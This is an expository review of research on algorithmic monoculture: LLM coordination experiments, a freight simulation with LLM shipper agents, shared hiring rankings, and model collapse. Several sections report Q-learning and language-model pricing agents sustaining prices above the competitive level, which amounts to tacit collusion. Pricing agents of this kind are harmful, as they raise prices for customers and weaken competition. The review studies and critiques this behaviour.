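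Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. These types don't show that learning made the agents grow apart, because the researchers had given many of the agents personalities, such as optimist or pessimist. Better evidence may come from Whitehead, whom Mori and Johnson cite. Whitehead predicts that people who learn from their own rewards in the bar problem will split into those who regularly go and those who regularly stay at home.

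### Why competition can favour varied models

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) applies the same idea to people who use generative models to make things for sale. In one example, two producers each make one of two designs. Design X is worth 3 and design Y is worth 2, but if both producers make the same design, they split its value.

Let p be the probability that a producer makes X. If the rival uses this probability too, making X earns 3(1 − p/2) on average, and making Y earns 1 + p. These are equal when p is 0.8. At any higher probability, the rival would make X so often that Y would earn more.

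| How the producers choose | Probability of making X | Chance that the designs match | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Equilibrium | 80% | 68% | 3.6 |
| Best shared probability | 60% | 52% | 3.8 |

Competition makes the producers more varied, but not as varied as would be best for them jointly. A producer that makes X considers that it may have to share the value, but not that it reduces the rival's earnings. With three producers, the equilibrium probability of making X falls to about 68%, and it approaches 60% as more producers join. Raghavan proves that adding competitors never makes the equilibrium less varied, even when there are many possible designs.

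In Raghavan's model, producers who use the same tool can change how often they get each answer, but not which answers the tool ranks as more likely, so using a different tool can be valuable. Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score less if others give the same answer. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when it played alone, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. But Phi-3.5 scored more when there were many players, because it could produce a wider range of valid answers.

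Raghavan concludes that generative AI is unlikely to keep making content more alike in competitive markets. This depends on producers doing worse when their content is similar, which isn't always the case. For example, a homework problem is usually just as useful to a teacher if another teacher sets a similar one. Raghavan calculated the equilibria from samples of the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show that producers would reach those equilibria by learning from sales.

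### Whether language models can avoid matching

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make different choices when they aren't rewarded for matching. They asked 301 people and 16 models to answer 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Each question had three versions. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. The coordination version rewarded participants for matching an unseen partner, and the divergence version rewarded them for giving a different answer.

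The results show how often two partners gave the same answer:

| Partners | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentive in the right direction, but copies of the same model still matched far more often than people did when matching meant losing the reward. Results varied widely between models. In the divergence version, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, compared with 93% for copies of Gemma3-27B.

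The models often recognised that they should choose something obscure, but when the partner is a copy, both may reason their way to the same obscure answer. Telling models that their partner was a copy made no significant difference on average, though it helped those that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. When two copies of a model both did this, they chose the same answer 12% of the time, less than half as often as when they simply tried to differ. When only one copy did it, they matched 4% of the time, about as often as people do. A firm could therefore reduce crowding by having its agent choose at random among good options, even if its rivals used the same model.

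Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't bring the models down to the human rate. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better. Each question was a separate request, so the experiment measures how well models avoid each other without any results to learn from. Repeated losses might eventually make their answers differ more.

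### A freight market where crowding raises prices

The freight simulation in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* does give agents results. Each day for 30 days, 50 shippers each use a language model to rank three of 20 carriers. If the first choice is full, the load goes to the second and then the third. Carriers that get more demand than they can handle raise their prices, and customers' ratings accumulate after deliveries. The models don't retrain, but their prompts contain current prices, ratings and the shipper's recent history.

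In five runs with GPT agents that could see all 20 carriers, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, their share of recent first choices had fallen to 42%, compared with about 18% if shippers had chosen at random. In one run, the early favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum allowed.

Limited capacity was the main reason demand spread out, and prices mainly affected how quickly it did. When prices responded at a fifth of the usual speed, the favourites declined more slowly but ended at about the same level. The average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of transport.

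Freezing the ratings or displaying carriers' true reliability made no detectable difference to how concentrated shippers' choices became. Ratings could have protected the early favourites because carriers that nobody chooses get no reviews, but full carriers and high prices led shippers to try new ones, whose ratings approached their true reliability within the month. However, reliability in this simulation affected only reviews and not whether a load arrived, so shippers lost nothing by ignoring it.

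In some markets, shippers kept choosing the same few carriers. Across ten runs with live ratings, the top three carriers ended with an average of 46% of recent first choices, but in some runs they kept more than 60%. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the average to 29%, because shippers could avoid full carriers from the first day. Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents reduced it only to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. All three models had tended to choose the same carrier at first.

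The early agreement also hid the different priorities that the shippers' instructions gave them. In one market, the first favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, so it appealed to shippers that cared about either cost or reliability. After popular carriers raised their prices, no carrier suited both groups so well. In the last week of a typical run, shippers that put cost first chose carriers charging 0.50 on average, while those that put reliability first chose carriers charging 1.48.

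## When similarity between agents does harm

Agents can harm each other by choosing the same option, even when it is a good one. In one of the freight markets, the carrier that most shippers wanted on the first day was cheap and reliable, but it couldn't carry everyone's loads. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also simulates shippers that all rank carriers by one fixed formula. When these shippers could see all 20 carriers, they found carriers for only 23% of their loads, compared with about 90% when language models chose.

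The usual argument against monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or nearly the same model, is about shared mistakes:

1. Agents become alike.
2. Their errors then fall on the same cases.
3. Errors that coincide cost more than the same number of scattered errors.
4. No agent gains by being different, so the similarity lasts.

The argument works the same way whether the agents became alike through retraining, a common supplier or common data.

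### Why coinciding errors can cost more

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain how a shared data set can produce shared errors. Suppose several lenders train on the same 2,000 past loans, and one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky on paper. There is a 14% chance that the 2,000 loans include nobody from this group. In that case, the lenders have no evidence that these applicants are safe, and all of them may reject them. A lender can reduce errors that come from random choices during training by training again on the same data, but this doesn't fix errors caused by missing cases.

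Agents can do more harm when their errors coincide, even if they make no more errors. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, most of the good applicants rejected by one lender can borrow from the other, and only 1% of all good applicants can't borrow from either. If their errors are identical, 10% can't borrow from either.

### A hiring market in which both firms lose

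Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that shared errors can also hurt the firms that make them. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own private ranking of the applicants or a more accurate ranking that a vendor offers to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

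For a small example, suppose there are three applicants. One is worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and the other two are worth nothing. The rankings place the good applicant as follows:

| Ranking | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Each firm's own | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If the firms' own rankings make independent errors, a firm earns on average:

| Ranking the firm uses | Rival uses its own | Rival uses the vendor's |
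|---|---|---|
| Its own | 44 | 40.5 |
| The vendor's | 50.5 | 42.5 |

Each firm earns more with the vendor's ranking whatever its rival does, so both use it and earn 42.5 each. If both had used their own rankings, they would have earned 44 each. With the vendor's ranking, both firms miss the good applicant whenever it ranks that person last, which happens 15% of the time. With their own rankings, the firm that hires first misses the good applicant 40% of the time, but the other firm finds that person in 70% of those cases, so both miss only 12% of the time.

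Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for private rankings of any accuracy, some more accurate shared ranking has this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person ranked first on either list must be better on average than the person ranked second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. One standard model of ranking errors always meets these conditions. In another, sharing a ranking affects the outcome only through the ranking's accuracy.

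The losses in the worked examples are small. In one, the shared ranking lowers the firms' total by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

### Whether firms have a reason to differ

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against most objections, although Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring model. They argue, for example, that if all the other firms rely on the same ranking, a firm with different information can hire good people whom the others overlook.

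In the example above, a firm gains by leaving the vendor's ranking only if its own information is good enough. While its rival keeps the vendor's ranking, a firm would earn 40.5 by leaving and 42.5 by staying, so it stays. But if private rankings put the good applicant first 65% of the time instead of 60%, and were equally likely to put them second or last the rest of the time, the firm would earn about 43.6 by leaving. One firm would then use the vendor's ranking and the other its own, which is also the best arrangement for the two firms together.

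*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies markets where firms share an algorithm's ranking of applicants and too many of them pursue the same people. Total welfare can improve greatly when firms take this crowding into account instead of just following the algorithm's recommendation.

### Whether one model can combine many

Hedden and Raghavan point out that a vendor could build a shared model by averaging many firms' assessments. In their simulated markets of 1,000 candidates, each firm's estimate of a candidate contains an independent error. Firms that share the average of all the estimates hire the best people. Firms that each use their own estimate do almost as well, and firms that share a single estimate that hasn't been averaged do worse.

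This suggests that part of the apparent benefit of variety comes from having more information. Ten independent estimates contain more information than one, and averaging them uses all of it in every decision. But the estimates are hard to obtain in practice. Hedden and Raghavan note that to reproduce the judgement of many hiring managers, a vendor would have to ask all of them, which might defeat the purpose of automating the work.

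They also doubt that separate firms would make independent errors, because people share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. If the firms' private rankings already contain similar errors, replacing them with a shared ranking does less harm.

### A limit on the firms' losses

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best total the firms could achieve with the available rankings is at most twice the total in their worst equilibrium, for any number of firms and rankings. The ratio of these two totals is called the price of anarchy. In the three-applicant example, the best total is 91, with one firm using each kind of ranking, and the equilibrium total is 85, so the ratio is about 1.07.

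The proof divides the people hired in the best arrangement into those whom a firm earlier in the queue would already have taken in equilibrium and those who would still be available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total includes that half. Otherwise, the second group accounts for more than half. If each firm, on its own, switched to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, the firms' expected values would add up to at least the second group's share. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the equilibrium total must be at least as large as that share.

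The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Each firm hires one person, and the firms choose in random order.
- An applicant is worth the same to every firm, and never less than zero.
- Different rankings make independent errors.
- For any two places on a list, a ranking is at least as likely to put two applicants there in the right order as in the wrong one.

Biased rankings can violate the last assumption. If the right order may be only half as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to 5. With no restriction on the rankings, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan also drop the assumption about applicants' value, constructing markets where bad hires cost more than they produce and the shared ranking turns a positive total into a negative one.

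A bound of 2 still allows a market to lose almost half its potential value. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with many firms and two good candidates of nearly equal worth. One shared ranking always puts the better candidate first but lists everyone else at random. If all the firms use it and the pool is very large, they almost certainly miss the other good candidate. Another shared ranking would lead them to hire both, but a firm that switched to it alone would gain nothing. The bound also counts only the value firms get from their hires, so it leaves out harm to applicants and customers.

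### People whom every employer rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looks for repeated rejection in about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants play computer games, and one of several hundred models uses their results to determine whether they are recommended for a job.

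On average, the models recommended against 42% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failing, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received none, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

Some of these people may have been weak candidates for every job they applied for, in which case competent employers working separately would have rejected them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections looked statistically independent. But the researchers had made those applications about equally appealing, so firms had less reason to reject the same ones. The comparison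 therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from employers sharing a vendor.

Reused data may also contribute. The company keeps each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against every application made in that time. Still, in a simulation of 939 applicants, 52 of 495 models recommended even the least successful applicant.

Hedden and Raghavan object that monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one goes without whether or not the employers share a ranking. When nothing is known about the rankings, each person has a one-in-three chance of going without either way. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it doesn't apply to opportunities without a fixed number of places. It also depends on the assumption that being considered by a human recruiter has little value unless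 it leads to a job, which some critics of monoculture dispute.

Even with a fixed number of places, similarity can change who gets them. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study groups whose scores agree to different degrees across colleges. Suppose two equally popular colleges have places for 52% of applicants in total, and applicants come from two equally large groups. Scores at each college are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A person's two scores are either identical or independent:

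| Whose two scores are identical | Score needed | Get their first choice | Group 1 without a place | Group 2 without a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 69 | 31% | 48% | 48% |
| Group 1's | 60 | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 48 | 52% | 48% | 48% |

When only group 1's members are sure to get the same score from both colleges, a low score at one leaves them no second chance at the other, while group 2's members still have one. Each college treats the groups equally, so an audit of one college wouldn't detect the difference. But similarity also lets more applicants get their first choice. More people qualify at both colleges, but each of them takes only one place, so the colleges have to accept lower scores to fill the rest.

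### Customers and users of prices

Sellers who become alike may gain at their customers' expense. Suppose two sellers each estimate what a customer will pay and charge either 10 or 6, with equal probability. A customer who takes the cheaper offer pays on average 7 if the estimates are independent and 8 if they are identical, even though each seller's average price is the same in both cases.

Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, find that consumer welfare falls as firms' predictions become more correlated. The more sensitive customers are to price, the more reason firms have to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. An incentive to differ can limit harm in hiring, but it is unreliable in pricing because sellers profit from being alike. Traders can also profit by holding back their trading in similar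 ways, as they did in Dou and colleagues' simulations, but people who rely on market prices for information lose.

In the freight market, crowding hurt the shippers who owned the agents. Telling shippers how much capacity each carrier had left raised their average surplus from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of transport. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose from 0.63 to 0.76, because fewer loads went unserved. These figures imply that carriers lost about 0.09, so part of the shippers' gain came from paying carriers less.

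### When agents keep learning

Most of these models compare fixed situations and leave out agents that retrain on the results of their own choices, so they can miss harm that builds up over time. If a good option does badly at first, agents with a shared record may all abandon it and never collect the data that would correct their mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They model agents that choose between two options and always take the one with the better average so far. Over a long enough period, several groups with separate records are more likely than one group with a shared record to produce enough data to identify the better option. But this result measures what someone with access to all the records could learn, so a group that has abandoned the better option doesn't benefit unless somebody tells it that the option is better.

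In a related simulation of repeated hiring, all the firms see one another's results and can differ only in what they know at the start. Firms that start with different samples do better than firms that all start with the same, equally small sample. Firms that start by pooling all the different samples lose much less than either group. Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that users with varied tastes also produce useful data.

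Retraining could also remove the independence that makes private rankings valuable. In the three-applicant example, suppose both firms retrain their private rankings on the same hiring results until the rankings are identical, but no more accurate. Each firm would then earn 40, down from 44 and less than the 42.5 it would earn with the vendor's ranking.

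## Splitting the data and separating the training

Firms could try to stay different by training on separate data, starting from different models or using different methods. Each measure works only against similarity that has a particular cause:

| Measure | Similarity it can reduce | Similarity it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Errors that come from gaps or accidents in one data set | Agreement on the same best answer, and habits of a shared starting model |
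| Separate starting models | Habits and errors that agents have before retraining | Whatever they learn from the same record |
| Different algorithms | Errors and responses that come from one method of learning | Agreement on the same best answer |
| Added randomness | Choices that coincide because programs have no reason to differ | Errors from cases that are missing from everyone's data |
| Different update times | Changes that happen at the same moment | Agreement that builds up slowly |
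| Fresh outside data | Errors that agents have fed back into the record | Similarity from using the same outside source |

Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly by their effect on prices or quality, not on similarity itself.

### Dividing one data set

Dividing a data set doesn't add any information to it. In the earlier lending example, one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a reliable group that looks risky on paper. Suppose a lender accepts this group only if its data include at least one member. The chances that two lenders miss the group are:

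| Data | A given lender misses the group | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same 2,000 loans | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Each uses a different half of the 2,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Each has its own 2,000 loans | 13.5% | 1.8% |

Splitting the 2,000 loans makes the lenders differ more often, but only because each of them makes more mistakes. The group is just as likely to be rejected by both. To halve that risk, the lenders need about 693 more loans in total, however they divide them. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this kind of data requirement in general.

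Splitting the data helps more with errors that don't come from missing cases. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Aden-Ali and colleagues that applies when some available rule classifies everyone correctly. In the worst case, two models trained on separate halves of the data share fewer errors than one model trained on all of it makes, and this advantage grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

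Randomness can help when the errors come from random choices made during training. Suppose a program wrongly rejects a certain applicant 10% of the time, and its decision about this applicant stays the same at least 99% of the time when it repeats the same random choices on a different data set. If three lenders run the program on one data set with different random choices, then by a theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the chance that all three reject the applicant is at most 2.7% for at least 90% of data sets. But programs this consistent need so much data that, for a small number of lenders, giving each one its own full-sized sample takes less.

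### Sixteen models that share their output

Hodel and West tested data splitting on language models that learn from one another's text. They began with identical copies of a small model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2, and a fixed amount of Wikipedia text. In separate runs, they divided the text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models. Each of the ten rounds had these steps:

1. Each model trained on its share of the text, which was real in the first round and generated after that.
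2. Each model wrote continuations of passages from its original share.
3. The researchers pooled the new text, shuffled it and dealt it out equally for the next round.

They measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text kept out of training, then averaged it over the models and rounds. A single model did best over the first three rounds for OPT-125m and the first two for GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best in both families. The single model and the pair started well but deteriorated quickly, while the group of sixteen started badly and improved.

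The best number of models rose further when Hodel and West ran OPT-125m for 20 rounds. With models of about 350 million parameters, nearly three times as large, a group of sixteen did best over ten rounds. That was the largest group they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from. The main experiment used about 800,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, so each of sixteen models received only 50,000, which explains their poor start. The disadvantage is smaller if each model has to serve only its own users. When Hodel and West trained two models on different collections and tested each on its own kind of text, the pair did better from the first round than one model trained and tested on both.

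Their explanation for the later benefit is that a model gains little from its own text, which mostly repeats what the model already represents and adds some errors. Text from a model that learned from other passages is more likely to contain something new. Several further experiments support this:

- A single model with a smaller share of the text, retrained on its own output, deteriorated about as much as one with all of it. Having less data was therefore not enough to prevent the decline.
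- Two copies that both started with all the text also deteriorated, so adding models was not enough either.
- An OPT model paired with a GPT-2 model did better than two models from the same family, even though all of them started with the same text. Separate starting models can therefore help without separate data.

Adding real data and varying the randomness of sampling made less difference. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped, mainly when there was only one model, but it barely changed the best number of models. Moderately random sampling helped the single model slightly, but very random sampling badly hurt the group of sixteen.

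After the first round, every model learned from the same shuffled pool, so the experiment doesn't show what independent training pipelines would do. It also measured quality, not similarity. Hodel and West call the number of models "diversity", but their formula uses only each model's share of the group, so its value would stay the same even if the models' outputs became identical.

The closest they come to measuring similarity is the spread of perplexity across models and passages, which narrowed between the first and last rounds. The spread narrowed even when there was only one model, so this isn't good evidence that models were becoming alike. The two goals also conflict, because the groups did well by exchanging text, but learning from a common pool can also give models the same style, as in the earlier example of formal and casual descriptions.

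### Pricing programs that trained with different rivals

Separate training can lower prices even when sellers use the same algorithm. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. By the end of training, the sellers had gained 70% to 87% of the difference between the Nash and monopoly profits, depending on their costs.

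The researchers then took one seller from each of two pairs that had trained under the same conditions but with different random numbers. When these two sellers competed without further learning, their profits fell to about the Nash level on average and didn't recover, however long they played.

Sellers trained in different pairs had learned incompatible responses. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still differ in how they punished a price cut and returned to the high price. Each seller's responses worked with its training partner, but with a seller from another pair they could lead to a different price or an endless cycle. The high profits therefore depended on the sellers having learned together, not just on using the same program.

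Profits also fell when a seller met a rival whose costs differed from those of its training partner. On average, the sellers lost 72% of the gain they had made in training. They lost most of it when the difference in costs was small. When the difference was large, the seller with lower costs often kept a high profit.

High prices returned when the programs could keep learning in the new market, even if they didn't try random prices again, but this took a long time. The original training took more than two million periods on average, which is nearly four years at one price change a minute. Eschenbaum and colleagues think learning for this long is unlikely to be practical in a real market.

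In some markets, high prices also survived the change of partner when each program could observe only its own previous price. This happened mainly when the sellers' costs were towards the upper end of the range. Once such a program stops learning, its next price depends only on its last one, so a new rival can't affect what it charges. When the programs kept learning, their profits fell.

Training the programs separately may not be enough. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that firms could first coordinate on the programs' design, including what the programs observe. Pricing specialists at rival firms might even arrive at a common design because they know one another's work.

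### Differences in patience, information, algorithm and size

A seller's patience affects whether it undercuts a rival. In the two-seller market, suppose both charge 5, and any price cut takes the price to the Nash level of 3.33 for good. The seller who cuts first earns 27.8 instead of 25 in that period, then 22.2 instead of 25 in every later one. The cut doesn't pay if the seller gives next period's profit a weight of at least 0.5 relative to this period's. At a shared price of 4, a weight of 0.2 is enough, so a seller with a weight of 0.3 would keep to a price of 4 but not to 5.

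Information matters because a seller can punish only the price cuts it detects. If the rival notices a cut only a quarter of the time, the weight needed to sustain a price of 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Keppo and colleagues derive conditions of this kind and compare them with experiments on language models. Their main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

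| Pair | Price above Nash | Average rounds before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one concerned only with current profit | 10% | 141 |
| One that sees the rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% | 151 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% | Limit reached |
| Language model and Q-learning program that continues learning | 8% | Limit reached |

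Agents with different goals or information reached similar prices sooner than two matching patient agents did, but those prices were lower. The differences therefore helped customers but didn't stop the sellers' prices from becoming similar.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in patience itself disrupts coordination, but their figures don't establish this. Two agents concerned only with current profit charged about the Nash price, and the mixed pair's 10% is close to halfway between that and the patient pair's 22%. One agent's impatience may therefore matter more than the difference between the two. The information experiment has a similar gap because it doesn't include a pair in which neither agent sees the other's prices.

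Using a different algorithm had a larger effect, but this comparison also changed more than one thing. The Q-learning program had trained with another Q-learning program before it met the language model. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that a new partner can be enough to end high prices, even if it uses the same algorithm. The 2% and 8% figures also come from the lower of the two prices in the last round, whereas the other rows use average prices.

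The difference in model size hardly lowered prices. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and often wrote about avoiding a price war. The smaller model experimented more, then learned to follow. They eventually charged about 1.75 and 1.80, compared with a Nash price of 1.47. Both models were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this experiment provides little evidence about models with separate origins.

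Prices remained high in a further test with GPT-5-mini, even when the agents differed. Two identical patient agents charged 57% more than the Nash price, while a pair with different patience charged 36% more and a pair with different information charged 42% more. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices much more. Two patient agents who received it charged about 1.04, barely above their cost of 1, even though they were identical.

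### Retraining at different times

Keppo and colleagues mention that real firms differ in update frequency, but they don't vary it. A forecasting example shows what varying it could change. Two agents forecast an outcome equal to 10 − 1.5 × their average forecast, and each update replaces an agent's forecast with the latest outcome. The only forecast that comes true when both agents make it is 4.

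If both agents start with a forecast of 5 and update at the same time, their forecasts move to 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and then 9.1, each further from 4 than the last. If they take turns, the first agent moves to 2.5, the second to 4.4, the first to 4.8 and the second to 3.1. Their forecasts eventually settle at 4 because each agent can react to the other's correction before making its own.

Taking turns stops both agents from correcting the same error at once, but they still end up with the same forecast. Different update times could also make sellers' price experiments less correlated, but would help less when both sellers' prices drift up or down together over many updates. Starting at different times also didn't reliably prevent collusion in the simulations in *The Illusion of Collusion*.

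### Whether firms would choose to be different

Firms that profit from being alike have little reason to adopt these measures. Jo and colleagues model two firms that predict whether each customer would pay a high price, then offer either that price or a discount. In one setting, 75% of customers would pay the high price, and a sale earns 3 at the high price and 1 at the discount. When only one firm offers the discount, 10% of the customers who would pay either price still buy from the more expensive firm.

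Suppose the firms can share a model that is right 60% of the time or each build their own, which is right 70% of the time. Their own models make independent errors. Under these assumptions, a firm's profit per 100 customers is:

| Firm's model | Rival uses the shared model | Rival builds its own |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, 60% accurate | 90 | 84 |
| Its own, 70% accurate | 82 | 89 |

Neither firm gains by being the only one to drop the shared model or the only one to adopt it, so either arrangement can last. Both firms earn slightly more with the shared model, even though it is less accurate. The shared model protects a firm that charges the high price, because its rival will charge that price too.

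Customers do worse with the shared model. Both firms offer only the high price to 40% of the customers who would pay only the discounted price, compared with 9% when the models are separate.

If the two kinds of model were equally accurate, firms in this setting would prefer the shared one unless more than about 42% of customers stayed with the more expensive firm. A cheaper rival is less of a threat when customers compare prices less. Firms that already use separate models would still find it hard to switch, since the first to do so would have its profit fall from 89 to 84 until the other followed. Jo and colleagues suggest that a firm could accept this loss publicly to invite its rival to do the same.

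They also tested the idea on census data from California, using income as a stand-in for what customers would pay. The firms trained their models on separate sets of 68,482 people and could choose between two methods. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were more accurate, but logistic regression, a simpler method, produced more similar errors. When customers were sensitive to price and the high price was much more profitable than the discount, both firms earned more if both used logistic regression. Even with separate data, the firms could make their errors more alike by choosing the same simple method.

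Firms have a different incentive when they lose by making the same choice, as in the hiring and freight examples. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether firms that set prices would deliberately make their systems alike.

### Measures that fail on their own

Agents that learn from separate data still become alike as they gather more of it, if all the data support the same answer. Suppose two shops estimate average spending from separate random samples of the same population, in which spending has a standard deviation of 10. Their estimates typically differ by about 1.4 with 100 customers each, but by about 0.14 with 10,000 each. Different algorithms also lead to the same result if each can find the right answer.

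A shared starting model can also outweigh separate data. Suppose two agents inherit an estimate of 10 for something whose true value is 20. Their own data give estimates of 19 and 21, but light retraining moves each agent only halfway, to 14.5 and 15.5. Both estimates are close together and far too low. If the second agent had started from 30, it would have reached 25.5. Retraining that completely replaced the old estimates would have produced 19 and 21 from any starting point.

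Separate starting models therefore matter most when retraining changes them little. If agents retrain heavily on one shared record, differences between their first versions tend to disappear, as they did for the hedge funds that forecast one price. Separate records aren't always enough either, since sellers who use only their own data can still reach high prices unless they also keep running independent price experiments.

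Each agent needs its own independent source of randomness, and enough of it. In Cao and Hu's model of pricing advice, for example, retraining can still favour high prices despite small random departures from the shared mode, as long as fidelity stays above the threshold. Fresh outside data won't keep agents from becoming alike if they all use the same source.

None of these measures can keep well-informed agents from becoming alike when they have the same goal and the same best answer. Their owners could make them differ only by accepting worse answers from some of them.

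## Legal limits on training from competitors' data

Some firms learn from their rivals' private records through a company that sells pricing software to all of them. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, describes the usual arrangement:

1. Each client pays the vendor a fee and hands over its own data, such as the rents in its signed leases.
2. The vendor adds data from other sources and trains a pricing model on all of it.
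3. The vendor feeds current data into the model and sends each client a recommended price.
4. The client accepts the price or sets a different one.

Rivals' data can enter at the second step or the third. Suppose the vendor learns from thousands of old leases, including rivals' leases, that raising the rent by 1% loses 2% of applicants. It then prices a flat using this figure and the building's own vacancies. Rivals' data helped train the model, but the calculation uses nothing about rivals' current position. If the vendor also enters the number of empty flats in a rival's building across the street, today's price depends on that rival's private information.

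### When a vendor runs a cartel

In a hub-and-spoke cartel, a supplier (the hub) coordinates competing customers (the spokes), who may never talk to each other. Harrington argues that a pricing vendor would be unusually good at this. It can adjust the cartel's price as demand changes, check from clients' data whether they charged it, and threaten to cut off any client that didn't.

But a vendor can also earn its fee honestly, by helping clients respond to changes in demand. This help makes cartels harder to identify and can strengthen them. A client that leaves a cartel to undercut the others loses the vendor's help, so the more useful the vendor is, the higher the markup it can build into prices before clients leave.

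Courts disagree about whether giving private data to the same vendor is evidence of an agreement among rivals. David Fisher, writing in *Antitrust* in 2025, reports that judges in two rental cases inferred an agreement partly because landlords gave such data to a company they knew was advising their competitors. Harrington replies that a firm might share its data without any agreement, since it could profit from the vendor's skill even if no rival signed up.

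*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) proposes different evidence, based on how much clients would pay for the software. If sellers have agreed that all or none of them will use it, each compares its profit when all use it with its profit when none do. Raising all the users' prices increases that difference, so the vendor designs the software to maximise their joint profit.

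If each seller decides alone whether to use the software, it compares using it with going without while its rivals keep theirs. High prices among rivals also help a seller without the software, because it can undercut them. In Harrington's model, the vendor therefore gains nothing by raising the average price and earns its fee only by helping clients adjust to demand.

The table applies Harrington's formulas to a market with many sellers and the same demand as the two-seller market. Each seller now responds to the average price of the others, and the constant of 10 is an average around which demand varies.

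| Sellers using the software | Users' average price with an agreement | Other sellers' price with an agreement | Average price without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.58 | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 3.90 | 3.41 | 3.33 |
| 75% | 4.35 | 3.54 | 3.33 |
| 100% | 5 | – | 3.33 |

An agreement should therefore make users' average price rise as more sellers adopt the software. Prices respond equally strongly to demand with or without an agreement, so that response doesn't help to detect one. An investigator with access to the software could also run it with different adoption rates and see whether its recommended prices rise with adoption.

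The test assumes that the vendor knows the true demand. If the vendor's estimates have omitted-variable bias, prices could rise with adoption without any agreement, because more sellers would be changing their prices together. A positive result would then be evidence of harm to customers, but weaker evidence of an agreement. Harrington discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel pricing hired him after he began the study.

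### Evidence from American rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied American flats from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out when management companies adopted pricing software, then matched these dates with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats, and about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Most used either RealPage's YieldStar or a competing product, LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

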